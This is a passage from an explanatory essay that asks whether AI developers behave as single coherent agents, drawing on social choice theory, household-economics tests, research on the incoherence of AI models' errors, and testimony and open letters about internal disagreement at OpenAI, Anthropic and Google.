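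The contradiction can also build up over months. List and Pettit imagined a political party that votes to cut taxes in January and to spend more on defence in June, then votes in September on whether to cut other spending. A different majority may win each vote. Outsiders who compare the three decisions may suspect the party of bad faith, even if every member voted sincerely and consistently.

List and Pettit based their account of group agency on this result and developed it in *Group Agency* (2011). A group that wants to pursue goals over time has to keep its judgments consistent, which sometimes requires adopting a view that most of its members reject. The group's view on a question therefore can't always be inferred from its members' views on that question. Jørgensen and colleagues set aside the group's reasoning and compare voting rules by how well describing the group as a single agent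 predicts its behaviour. If List and Pettit are right, a survey of a developer's staff may be a poor guide to what the developer will do, and may be least reliable for the developers that are strictest about keeping their judgments consistent.

### Letting one person decide

The simplest way to give a group consistent goals is to let one person with consistent goals decide for it. The unitary model then fits, as Krasner's point about presidents suggested.

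A group that lets one member decide loses what the others know. Condorcet showed how much their judgments can improve accuracy. If each person has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a product is safe, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three people and 84% with five. The gain disappears if the other members copy an opinion leader. If each member is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than one person.

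A single decider's authority also has limits. List and Pettit observed that company directors are implicitly responsible for keeping the company from contradicting itself, but that their decisions can be appealed and shareholders can, as a last resort, revolt. The unitary model is therefore safest for decisions that nobody would bother to appeal.

Someone whose preferences always match a group's decisions can seem to be in charge while only following others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes Zelig, a member of a committee of three who always takes on the preferences of whoever is closest, so he is always in the majority. By Arrow's definition Zelig is a dictator, though he has no influence. Similarly, if a chief executive always sided with the stronger faction, the executive's public statements would predict the company's decisions very well, but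 lobbying the executive would achieve nothing.

### Options on a line

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found a condition under which majority voting can't produce a cycle. The options must lie along a line, and each member must have a favourite point on it and like options less the further they are from that point. Such preferences are called single-peaked. If the number of voters is odd, the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other, beats every alternative.

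In the three-faction company, the options form a line from releasing now (R), through testing (T), to holding (H). The faction that ranks them H, R, T breaks Black's condition because it puts the middle option last. If someone persuaded its members that the tests were informative, they might switch to H, T, R. Testing would then beat both alternatives by two to one, whatever order the chair called the votes in. Discussion may often bring preferences into line with Black's condition like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on social choice describes experimental evidence consistent with this idea from people who had deliberated together, though it calls for more research.

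A board that meets Black's condition behaves like one person, but its apparent goals can stay the same even when a member's views change drastically. Suppose five directors want to delay a release by 0, 1, 2, 6 and 12 months. The board will choose two months. If the most worried director becomes convinced that the AI model could kill millions and now wants a ten-year delay, the board will still choose two months. But if the director who wanted two months reads the same evidence and now wants six, the board will choose six. A forecaster therefore needs to find the director in the middle and can largely ignore how strongly the others feel.

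The result also fails when the options differ in more than one respect, for example when directors must settle both the date of a release and whether to let anyone download the AI model. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no challenger can beat the average voter's favourite if winning takes 64% of the vote. Such a rule creates stability by making the group's existing policy hard to change, so a minority of 37% can keep a policy that everyone else wants to replace.

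### Voting on the reasons

The three reviewers could avoid contradicting themselves by voting only on the capability and the safeguards and letting the company's policy determine the rest. With the votes in the table, they would block the release. List and Pettit called this a priority strategy because the group decides which questions to answer first and derives its other answers from the first ones.

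Under this procedure, a group may do what most of its members oppose. In the worker-owned company, it would impose a pay sacrifice that every worker had rejected. The members must also agree on which questions to treat as premises, and List and Pettit saw no neutral way to choose. Someone sure that the release is harmless may reason backwards that the safeguards must be adequate.

A further drawback, particularly for a safety panel, is that the procedure that makes the company's decisions consistent also gives Reviewer B a reason to misreport a technical finding. B believes that the dangerous capability is present but that the safeguards are good enough, so B thinks a block would be wrong. If B reports honestly, the panel blocks the release. If B denies having seen the capability, only Reviewer A still affirms it, and the release goes ahead.

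A group can also avoid contradicting itself by requiring more than a simple majority. List showed that this works if the group accepts a statement only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members do, where *k* is the number of questions. With three questions, a statement needs more than two thirds of the panel, which means all three reviewers. They would then accept nothing in the table, and the company would have no official view on whether its AI model was dangerous. Its next step would depend on whether releases went ahead by default.

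### Shared beliefs and a common weighting

Arrow's framework uses only the order in which people rank options. If strength of preference counts too, there is more to work with. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a group utility function that is a weighted sum of the members' own. As Mongin (1994) states the theorem, suppose that each member and the group all maximise expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must take the form

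*U* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*,

where each *u* is one member's utility, each *a* is that member's weight and *b* is a constant.

Recall the launch that was worth 4 to someone cautious and 7 to the head of sales. Suppose waiting is worth 5 to both. If the more cautious person has weight *w* and the head of sales has weight 1 − *w*, launching is worth

4*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 3*w*

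to the company, which launches whenever *w* is below two thirds. This is the utility function that the unitary model needs.

But someone has to set *w* and keep it the same from one decision to the next. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Even people who disagree with him have to deal with colleagues who exaggerate how much they care. In firms like those Cyert and March described, *w* in effect changes from one department to the next.

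The members must also agree about the probabilities. Mongin showed in 1995 that when both values and beliefs differ, it is generally impossible to build expected-utility preferences for the group that respect every unanimous preference, unless one member is a dictator. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a story that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler made famous. Two gentlemen considering a duel each give themselves an 85% chance of winning. Victory is worth 1 to each, while defeat is worth −5 to the man who fears death and 0 to his reckless opponent. Staying at home is worth 0. The duel has an expected value of 0.1 for the fearful man and 0.85 for the reckless one, so both want to fight. But if we average their values and their beliefs, the duel is worth −0.75, which is worse than staying at home.

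Mongin (2016) called such agreement spurious unanimity and argued that an impartial observer has no reason to go along with it. Forecasters should also distrust it. Two directors may both support releasing an AI model, one because they think it is too weak to do harm and the other because they think it is powerful enough to make a fortune. A convincing test of the model's abilities will turn one of them against the release, whatever the result.

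Gilboa and colleagues showed that a group can average both its members' values and their beliefs if it has to follow unanimous preferences only when the members agree on the relevant probabilities. Dietrich found that such a group still doesn't respond to news as a single person would. In his version of the story, the reckless man is confident mainly because he may have a better weapon, and then both men learn that he doesn't. The fearful man now puts his own chance of winning at 94%, while the reckless man puts the fearful man's chance at 50%. The average is 72%, which makes the duel worth −0.19, so the group still declines. But one person who started with the group's averaged beliefs and heard the same news would put the chance at 83%, which would make the duel worth 0.08, and would fight.

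Dietrich proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a group can update like a single rational agent only if it combines its members' probabilities with a weighted geometric average, which multiplies them. People in meetings are more likely to take an ordinary average. A forecaster who assumes that a company will revise its estimates like one careful statistician can therefore predict the wrong decision, even when the forecaster is right about the company's values and evidence.

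### Four questions about a real organisation

Few organisations write down a complete decision procedure, and fewer publish one. But an outsider can often find out, at least roughly, who proposes, who can veto, who can act alone and who can reverse a decision.

Someone who controls which proposals are voted on can move the outcome away from what the median voter wants. Suppose the current plan is a six-month delay, and the five directors want delays of 0, 1, 2, 6 and 12 months. Only the chief executive, who wants no delay, can propose an alternative, which the board can accept or refuse. If the chief executive proposes immediate release, the median director, who wants two months, will prefer it to waiting six, as will the two directors who want even less delay. The board therefore accepts immediate release, although three of its five members wanted a delay of at least two months.

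If every director can veto the release until satisfied, the same board waits for twelve months. Vetoes favour whatever happens when nobody agrees on a change. The three factions in the earlier example each have a different favourite, so if each can veto any change of plan, the company sticks with its existing plan, whether that is to release, test or hold. Vetoes are also hard to avoid. Gibbard found that if a group relaxes Arrow's demand for a full ranking only by allowing inconsistent ties, and keeps his other conditions except the ban on dictators, power must lie with a fixed set of members, which may be a single dictator. The members of that set can decide for the group when they agree, and each holds a veto.

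If any director can release the AI model alone, the delay falls to zero. The five directors' preferences don't change with the rule, but an outsider would think the company reckless under this rule and extremely cautious if each director had a veto.

The power to reverse a decision matters most when preferences form a cycle. Suppose the three factions start by holding the AI model back, and any majority can reopen the question. A majority prefers testing to holding, so the company starts to test. A majority also prefers releasing to testing, so the company releases. Two of the three factions would now rather have held the model back, but the company can't undo the release if outsiders have already downloaded copies.

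## Testing the single-agent assumption against behaviour

An outsider who can't find out who can propose, veto or reverse an organisation's decisions may still be able to watch what it does when its circumstances change. A person buys the same lunch whichever pocket the money is in, and a company that behaves like one person should make the same choices whichever department holds the budget. Economists have tested married couples this way for decades. Jørgensen and colleagues, who built on Dennett's approach, give a general definition of what such a test has to establish.

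### Two routes to one prediction

The method compares two models of the same group. The detailed model contains every member's decision and whatever those decisions depend on. The simple model replaces the members with one agent that maximizes the expected value of a single utility function. If the simple model correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions, it is called a causal abstraction of the detailed model, and the group counts as a collective agent.

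An analyst might model a company as a single agent even though its five directors vote on each release. The analyst first decides what each part of the model stands for, such as "the company's decision" standing for the five votes. The analyst then needs one rule for translating outcomes, such as "three or more votes in favour mean that the company releases", and another for translating interventions. For example, showing two directors an alarming test result might translate into raising the company's estimate of the risk.

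There are now two ways to predict what happens after the directors see the result. The analyst can work out all five votes and translate them into a company decision. Or the analyst can translate the alarming result into a new company estimate and work out what one rational agent would do with it. The simple model is a causal abstraction if both routes lead to the same outcome, or the same probabilities, for every intervention that the translation covers. It must also match what the group does when nobody intervenes. (Information-theoretic tests, which researchers have tried on groups of AI agents, are an alternative.)

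If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, behaviour that matches it is no evidence of agency, as with Dennett's lectern. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore count a group as a genuine agent only if it responds differently in at least two circumstances.

They also proved that if no member is a genuine agent, because each would follow the same fixed rule however the consequences changed, the group can't be one either. The result assumes that the simple model keeps all the information the group acts on and that every intervention in it corresponds to something one could do to the members. For example, a company's staff might apply the same release checklist whether an accident would cost a thousand dollars or a billion. The company may behave very predictably, but the routines model describes it better than the unitary model does.

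### A whole with a goal that neither part has

Some groups pursue a goal that none of their members has. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of the actor-critic system, a common design for AI systems that learn from reward. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its designers score it on accuracy. The other part, the actor, picks an action, and its score is the critic's prediction for that action. The system as a whole pursues reward, although neither part is scored on the reward itself.

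Suppose that the first of two actions leads to a good state with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.6. The good state brings a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.2. An accurate critic predicts

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

for the first action and

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

for the second. The actor takes the second, just as a single agent that wanted reward would. If any of the four probabilities changes, the critic's predictions change and the actor's choice follows. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the match holds for all values of these probabilities, so a single reward-seeking agent is a causal abstraction of the pair.

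This explained how the system as a whole can have a reason to influence the state of the world when a standard method for finding incentives, applied to its two parts, implies that neither part does. A company could have the same structure. If the sales director's bonus depends on the finance department's profit forecasts, and the forecasters' bonuses depend on accuracy, the two departments together will pursue profit even if nobody in either cares about it.

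But a one-agent model that has worked for years can fail the first time someone tampers with a part it leaves out. The simple model leaves out the critic. If somebody bribes the forecasters to flatter one product, the sales director will push that product, and the model has no variable for the bribe.

Shared goals don't guarantee a collective agent. For example, suppose two departments are choosing between old and new software, and each gets 2 if both use the new software, 1 if both use the old, and 0 if they differ. A single agent in charge of both would always choose the new software, but separate departments may stay with the old because neither gains by switching alone. In Jørgensen and colleagues' version of this game, the players form a collective agent if each correctly assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt.

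### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Real groups seldom fit exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely different voting rules bring a country to behaving as one agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, from 99 in the smallest to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffer from the world total, by amounts that vary from person to person. The single-agent model gives each country the utility function

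*A*·*q* − *B*·*q*² − *D*·*Q*²,

where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the world's. Individual citizens have utility functions of the same form. Setting the derivative to zero gives the country's best choice,

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

Suppose there are only two countries, both with *A* = 8, *B* = 1 and *D* = 0.5. In equilibrium, each emits 2 units. If a campaign in the first country lowers its *A* to 4, that country cuts its emissions to 0.5. Because the first country emits less, the second raises its own emissions to 2.5. Modelling each country as a single agent therefore gives definite predictions, including about the country that had no campaign.

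In the simulation, the researchers imitated taxes and advocacy by reducing how much citizens gained from pollution. They used 1,000 such interventions to train a neural network to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in their country's preferences, and tested it on 500 new ones. The baseline always predicted that pollution would stay at its level before any intervention.

| | Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting | Median voting | Random dictator |
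|---|---|---|---|
| Error of single-agent model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Error of baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Difference | −95.0% | −88.6% | +9.3% |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments make it in their interest to report honestly. The country then chooses the level of pollution with the highest total utility. The sum of utility functions of this form has the same form, so each country is exactly one agent, whose utility function is Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal weights for all citizens. The remaining error comes from the neural network's estimates.

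Median voting offers no such guarantee, since the outcome follows the voter in the middle. The single-agent model probably still did well because each country had about a hundred voters or more, and in a group that size the median shifts smoothly as opinions change. On a board of five, the median can jump or not move at all.

The random dictator is the most instructive case. Each time, the rule picks one citizen from each country and follows that person's preferences. The citizen's goals are perfectly consistent, so anyone who knew which citizen it was could use the equation above without error. But the neural network was given only the interventions, which don't determine who will be picked. The model did worse than the baseline even though the researchers supplied an average for *D*/*B* instead of having the model estimate one. A developer whose decisions depend on which executive handles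 them would fail the test in the same way, even if each executive were consistent.

These percentages don't carry over to real countries. Jørgensen and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and say that Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting is unrealistic. They gave citizens and countries utility functions of the same form, kept the interventions small, and changed only one of the three things citizens care about. Researchers also can't run a thousand experiments on a real country.

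The translation can also fit any levels of pollution, because setting each country's *A*/*B* to 2*q* + 2(*D*/*B*)*Q* makes those levels an equilibrium. A good enough neural network could therefore fit any group whose output depends predictably on what happens to its members, even if the group's responses don't resemble the pursuit of a goal. A stricter test would leave one country's citizens alone and change only what the other countries do. If the country is a single agent of the assumed kind, it must cut its own pollution by *D*/*B* for every unit that the world total rises. The researchers used this relationship to estimate *D*/*B*, but the errors in the table measure only overall fit.

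### Who receives the money

Economists who study families have tests that are strict in this way, because their theory specifies in advance what a single agent would not do. They too use the term "unitary model", for a couple that behaves as if it had one utility function, either because the partners agree or because one of them decides. Such a couple buys the goods it likes best from those it can afford on its total income. If £10 a week moves from the husband to the wife, the couple's total income and preferences stay the same, so it should buy the same things. Economists call this prediction income pooling.

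Comparing couples in which the wife earns more with couples in which she earns less is a poor test of whether a couple acts as a single agent. A woman who takes a job may need different clothes and have less time to cook, so the couple's spending may differ no matter who makes the decisions at home. A good test needs money to shift from one spouse to the other for reasons unrelated to how the couple lives.

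Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found such a case in Britain. In the late 1970s, the government began paying a substantial child allowance to wives. Much of this support had previously come through lower tax on the husband's pay. The researchers used the government's Family Expenditure Survey to compare spending on clothing before and after the change, because clothing is one of the few goods in a survey that can be linked to particular family members. Spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's. A couple that pooled its income would have had no reason to change its spending in this way.

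Married couples without children, whom the reform didn't affect, showed no similar shift, so a simultaneous change in fashions or prices is an unlikely explanation. A more serious problem is that the reform also replaced a tax reduction with a cash payment, and a payment labelled as for children might lead even a perfectly united couple to spend more on them. The label wouldn't readily explain the increase in spending on women's clothing, so the evidence against pooling is strong, though not quite conclusive.

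### Prices as a test

Couples also reveal whether they act as one person by how they respond to prices. Suppose tea goes up by a penny a packet, and a couple receives just enough extra income to be no worse off. They will probably buy a little more coffee. If the couple maximises one utility function, the extra coffee that they buy per penny on tea must equal the extra tea that they would buy per penny on coffee. In symbols, with *q* for quantities, *p* for prices and *x* for total spending, the compensated effect of good *j*'s price on purchases of good *i* is

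*S*ᵢⱼ = ∂*q*ᵢ/∂*p*ⱼ + *q*ⱼ ∂*q*ᵢ/∂*x*,

and for a single agent *S*ᵢⱼ = *S*ⱼᵢ for every pair of goods. This property is called Slutsky symmetry. Nobody goes shopping with it in mind, which makes it a good test, since a couple can't satisfy it just by wanting to look united.

*Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori, 1998) tested symmetry on a series of Canadian surveys of household spending. The data contradicted symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. If a badly chosen equation or poor price data had caused the failure, symmetry would probably have failed for people living alone too. The data also contradicted income pooling for couples.

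Browning and Chiappori then tested a replacement, the collective model. In this model the couple still wastes nothing, in the sense that no other use of the money would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. It maximises

*μ*·*u*₁ + *u*₂,

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the partners' utilities and *μ* measures the first partner's power. If *μ* never changed, this would be a fixed weighted sum of the kind that Harsanyi derived, and the couple would be a single agent. But *μ* may depend on prices and on who receives the income. Prices can then break Slutsky symmetry, though only in a restricted way, because all their effects on power pass through one number. (In matrix terms, the table of compensated price effects must be a symmetric matrix plus one of rank one.)

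Browning and Chiappori found that the couples' behaviour satisfied every restriction they tested, but concluded only that the collective model was a plausible next step. They were right to be cautious, because data can fit a model simply because they are too noisy to contradict it. Some households also waste resources. For example, families in rural Burkina Faso farmed women's plots less intensively than men's, even after allowing for other differences.

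The Canadian result is still useful for thinking about larger organisations, because it suggests that a group that isn't one agent need not be in disarray. The couples' behaviour was consistent with a well-run partnership whose priorities shift with the balance of power.

### The same test for an AI company

An AI developer spends money on many things, and different people want different amounts of each. Let *x* be its total budget, let *z* describe who controls the budget, and let *g*ᵢ(*x*, *z*) be its spending on item *i*. If the developer is one agent, *z* makes no difference, so

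∂*g*ᵢ/∂*z* = 0 for every *i*.

To see what a failure would look like, suppose a developer has $100 million to divide between safety testing and product development. The head of safety would put 60% into testing and the head of product 20%. If they reach an efficient compromise in which the head of safety has a share *m* of the power, and both have utility functions of a standard kind (logarithmic in each type of spending), testing receives

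0.6*m* + 0.2(1 − *m*) = 0.2 + 0.4*m*

of the budget. With *m* at a quarter, that is $30 million. If the board then puts the head of safety in charge of allocating computing power, and *m* rises to a half, testing gets $40 million. The total hasn't changed, so a single agent would have gone on spending $30 million.

*The Economics of the Family* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) defines a distribution factor as something that affects the members' power but not their preferences or budget. With two such factors, an analyst can also test the collective model. Suppose that control over computing power adds $10 million to testing and $5 million to research on how AI models work, all taken from other spending. If a seat on the release committee adds $6 million to testing, it should add $3 million to that research, because both factors affect spending only by shifting power between the members.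 If it adds nothing to the research, an efficient bargain doesn't explain the spending. The cause may instead be a routine that gives committee members a say over testing alone.

How a developer's spending changes as it grows does not, on its own, show whether it acts as a single agent. As Browning and colleagues point out, if prices never vary, any pattern of spending at different levels of income is compatible with maximising one utility function. If a developer triples its revenue and cuts the share going to safety, its leadership may be divided, or it may be united and regard safety as a fixed cost.

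The hardest part is finding a change of control that doesn't result from a change of mind. A board that has just become worried about accidents may give the head of safety a bigger budget, but it would have spent more on testing no matter who controlled the money. In the best cases, as in the British reform, control changes for unrelated reasons, such as an executive's illness or a merger that combines two departments.

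The safety team must also have real control over how much is spent on testing. If it receives $10 million of its own and the company quietly withdraws $10 million of other support, testing has no more money than before, as the one-agent model predicts. This is a reason not to treat an announced safety budget as evidence until the total spending on testing is known.

A clear failure of the test would not show its cause. The new controller may have different goals, or may know things that the previous one didn't, as in Marschak and Radner's teams. Giving both controllers the same information and repeating the decision would help to show which explanation is right. Browning and Chiappori had surveys of many households, while an analyst of AI companies has only a handful of firms and rarely sees their internal budgets. An auditor with access could run a rough version of the test by recording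 what each department would buy with a given sum before anyone decides which department will get it.

### Less coherent and more powerful

A developer that failed all these tests could still be very capable. Arguments about AI risk often assume that a very capable system will also be very coherent, meaning that its behaviour across situations will fit one stable set of goals. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned this assumption in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), using a small survey that included organisations.

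In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, volunteers listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The instructions explained coherence partly as how well a single fixed utility function accounts for an entity's behaviour, so for organisations the survey came close to measuring how well people think the unitary model fits. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the raters his hypothesis that smarter entities are less coherent. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

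He called the result suggestive, and it is hard to put much weight on it. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The instructions also mentioned self-undermining behaviour, which is different from having complicated goals. A university's purpose is harder to state than a thermostat's, but the university may still teach, treat patients and run a football team well.

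The choice of organisations may have created part of the pattern. An organisation can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded, and one that is neither seldom comes to mind. In a list of well-known organisations, the cleverer ones will therefore tend to be less single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated among organisations generally.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements, though only of AI models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave AI models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into bias, which is the same mistake every time, and variance, which is inconsistency between attempts. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error due to variance:

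variance / (bias² + variance).

If the right answer is 10, an AI model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, and an error-incoherence of 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time has the same squared error and an error-incoherence of 1.

The AI models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and now well behind the best. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even among attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the results were noisy.

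One of their results applies to any group that averages its members' answers. Averaging *n* independent attempts divides the variance by *n* but does not change the bias. If bias² is 4 and variance is 12, a single attempt has an error of 16, and three quarters of that is variance. The average of twelve attempts has an error of 5, and a fifth of that is variance. The group is more accurate than its members, but its remaining mistakes look much more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

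In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objected that an AI model could score as highly incoherent while hardly ever going wrong, if its rare errors were inconsistent, and that a broken program that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. Both points are correct. They show that error-incoherence is a poor guide to whether something can pursue a goal effectively, though they don't refute the measurements. An expert player of the missile-inspection game would also vary its moves from one round to the next, because that is the best strategy.

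RobertM also thought that the evidence on size leaned against the paper's emphasis. Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion, and their revised summary restricts it to errors. In it, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of task length their most robust finding. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation for that finding. For many questions, a short argument may be able to make only one answer plausible, while a long argument could do so for several. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of which AI model answered them.

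For organisations, the most important objection is that an organisation can become more powerful as it becomes less coherent. In the discussion under RobertM's post, one commenter agreed that Google is less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but added that it is also more capable. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this, suggesting that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. By that formula, ten fully coordinated people count as 10, and 10,000 people who waste 60% of their effort working against one another count as 4,000.

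Evidence of infighting at an AI developer is therefore a reason to doubt predictions based on the chief executive's goals, but a poor reason to expect the developer to achieve little. Such evidence also bears on Friedman's argument that competition leaves only firms that behave like single-minded maximisers. Sohl-Dickstein proposed checking whether institutions that have survived longer are more coherent than others of similar intelligence. They might not be, because competition can reward growth that makes the unitary model fit worse. For example, a firm that doubles its staff while the coherent share of its work falls from 80% to 50% still does a quarter more coherent work.

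## What is known about disagreement inside AI companies

Outsiders know far more about disagreements inside OpenAI than inside any other AI developer. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company in 2024, and its executives testified under oath in the case. Evidence about the other developers comes mostly from open letters, resignations and employees' posts, and employees who resign or speak publicly are unlikely to be typical.

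### The OpenAI board crisis

In November 2023 a nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI. Its members were the chief executive, Sam Altman, the president, Greg Brockman, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors. On 17 November Sutskever and the independent directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts.

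According to the testimony, this quarrel was mainly about honesty, though many outsiders took it for a dispute between a cautious board and a chief executive who wanted to move fast. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever told the court he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite. Neither complaint is about how fast to build AI, although Sutskever added that such conduct didn't help anyone create safe AI.

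*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony about a dispute over a safety rule. She said Altman once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new AI model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. If she is right, a release could depend on what one executive told another. Her account reverses the usual principal-agent problem, in which a subordinate misleads the boss.

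The directors did not share information freely with one another either. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent his 52-page memo about Altman to the independent directors rather than the whole board. After Altman's dismissal, the remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. During the same few days, OpenAI's largest investor was offering to hire its staff and the staff were threatening to accept, so it is hard to see what "OpenAI wanted" could mean at that time.

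This evidence has weaknesses, even though it was given under oath. Sutskever and Murati now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also testified that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a great deal by damaging the company. He recalled that the other directors were much keener on the merger than he was, but one of them, Helen Toner, publicly denied it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle such conflicts or establish who was telling the truth in 2023.

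Several of the people involved left during 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. Both left in May, and Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, reportedly never supplied it, and then disbanded the team. Murati left in September. Leike said he left because he disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. Observers often explain the other departures the same way, but the testimony suggests that some of them had as much to do with distrust of Altman.

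### Surveys and signatures

Nobody appears to have published a survey of a random sample of staff at any leading AI developer, which would be the obvious way to find out whether they agree. Existing surveys cover other people. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Many of these researchers work at universities. GovAI's *New Survey* asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what the companies should do, which is a different question from what employees believe.

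The closest thing to a staff survey comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin. In 2026 it invited employees of six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to say anonymously what concerns they had and what stopped them from raising them. AIWI has promised a report, but participation is voluntary, and employees with a grievance are more likely to answer a whistleblowers' group. Employees also need not name their employer, and AIWI doesn't compare companies, so readers won't be able to tell from the results which company is the most divided.

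Open letters give firmer numbers, but the numbers are harder to interpret. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026) reproduces a count of signatures by company, with headcounts from LinkedIn.

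| | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The 90% of Anthropic's staff who did not sign the statement do not necessarily disagree with it. Some probably had not seen it, had no opinion or never sign anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. The signatories blamed competition rather than management, because competition leaves every company afraid to slow down alone. About a quarter of those who had signed by the day of publication withheld their names, which suggests that some employees saw a risk in signing even though their own bosses had endorsed the statement.

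A letter that Google and OpenAI staff signed earlier in 2026 is better evidence of internal disagreement. Anthropic had rejected terms that the US Department of War wanted for military use of its AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement. The signatories therefore joined a competitor's employees in opposing something their own employers seemed about to do. A race model with one player per company cannot represent these employees separately from their employers.

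### People who left and people who stayed

Jacob Coxon researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". His account is valuable because few people have worked at both companies and been willing to compare them in public. But like the unitary model, it attributes one state of mind to thousands of people at each company.

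Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also said he believed the company was trying its best. Coxon and Hubinger seem to want the same outcome and see similar risks, but they differ over whether working at Anthropic makes the outcome better or worse. So the number of resignations is a poor measure of how worried a company's staff are.

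Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that at AI developers in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". People often imagine the reverse. Statements by several senior people fit his claim. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its AI models at full speed for much longer. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wondered in public for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). But journalists quote senior people more than junior ones, so such statements would come mostly from senior people even if Marks were wrong.

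### Anonymous accounts

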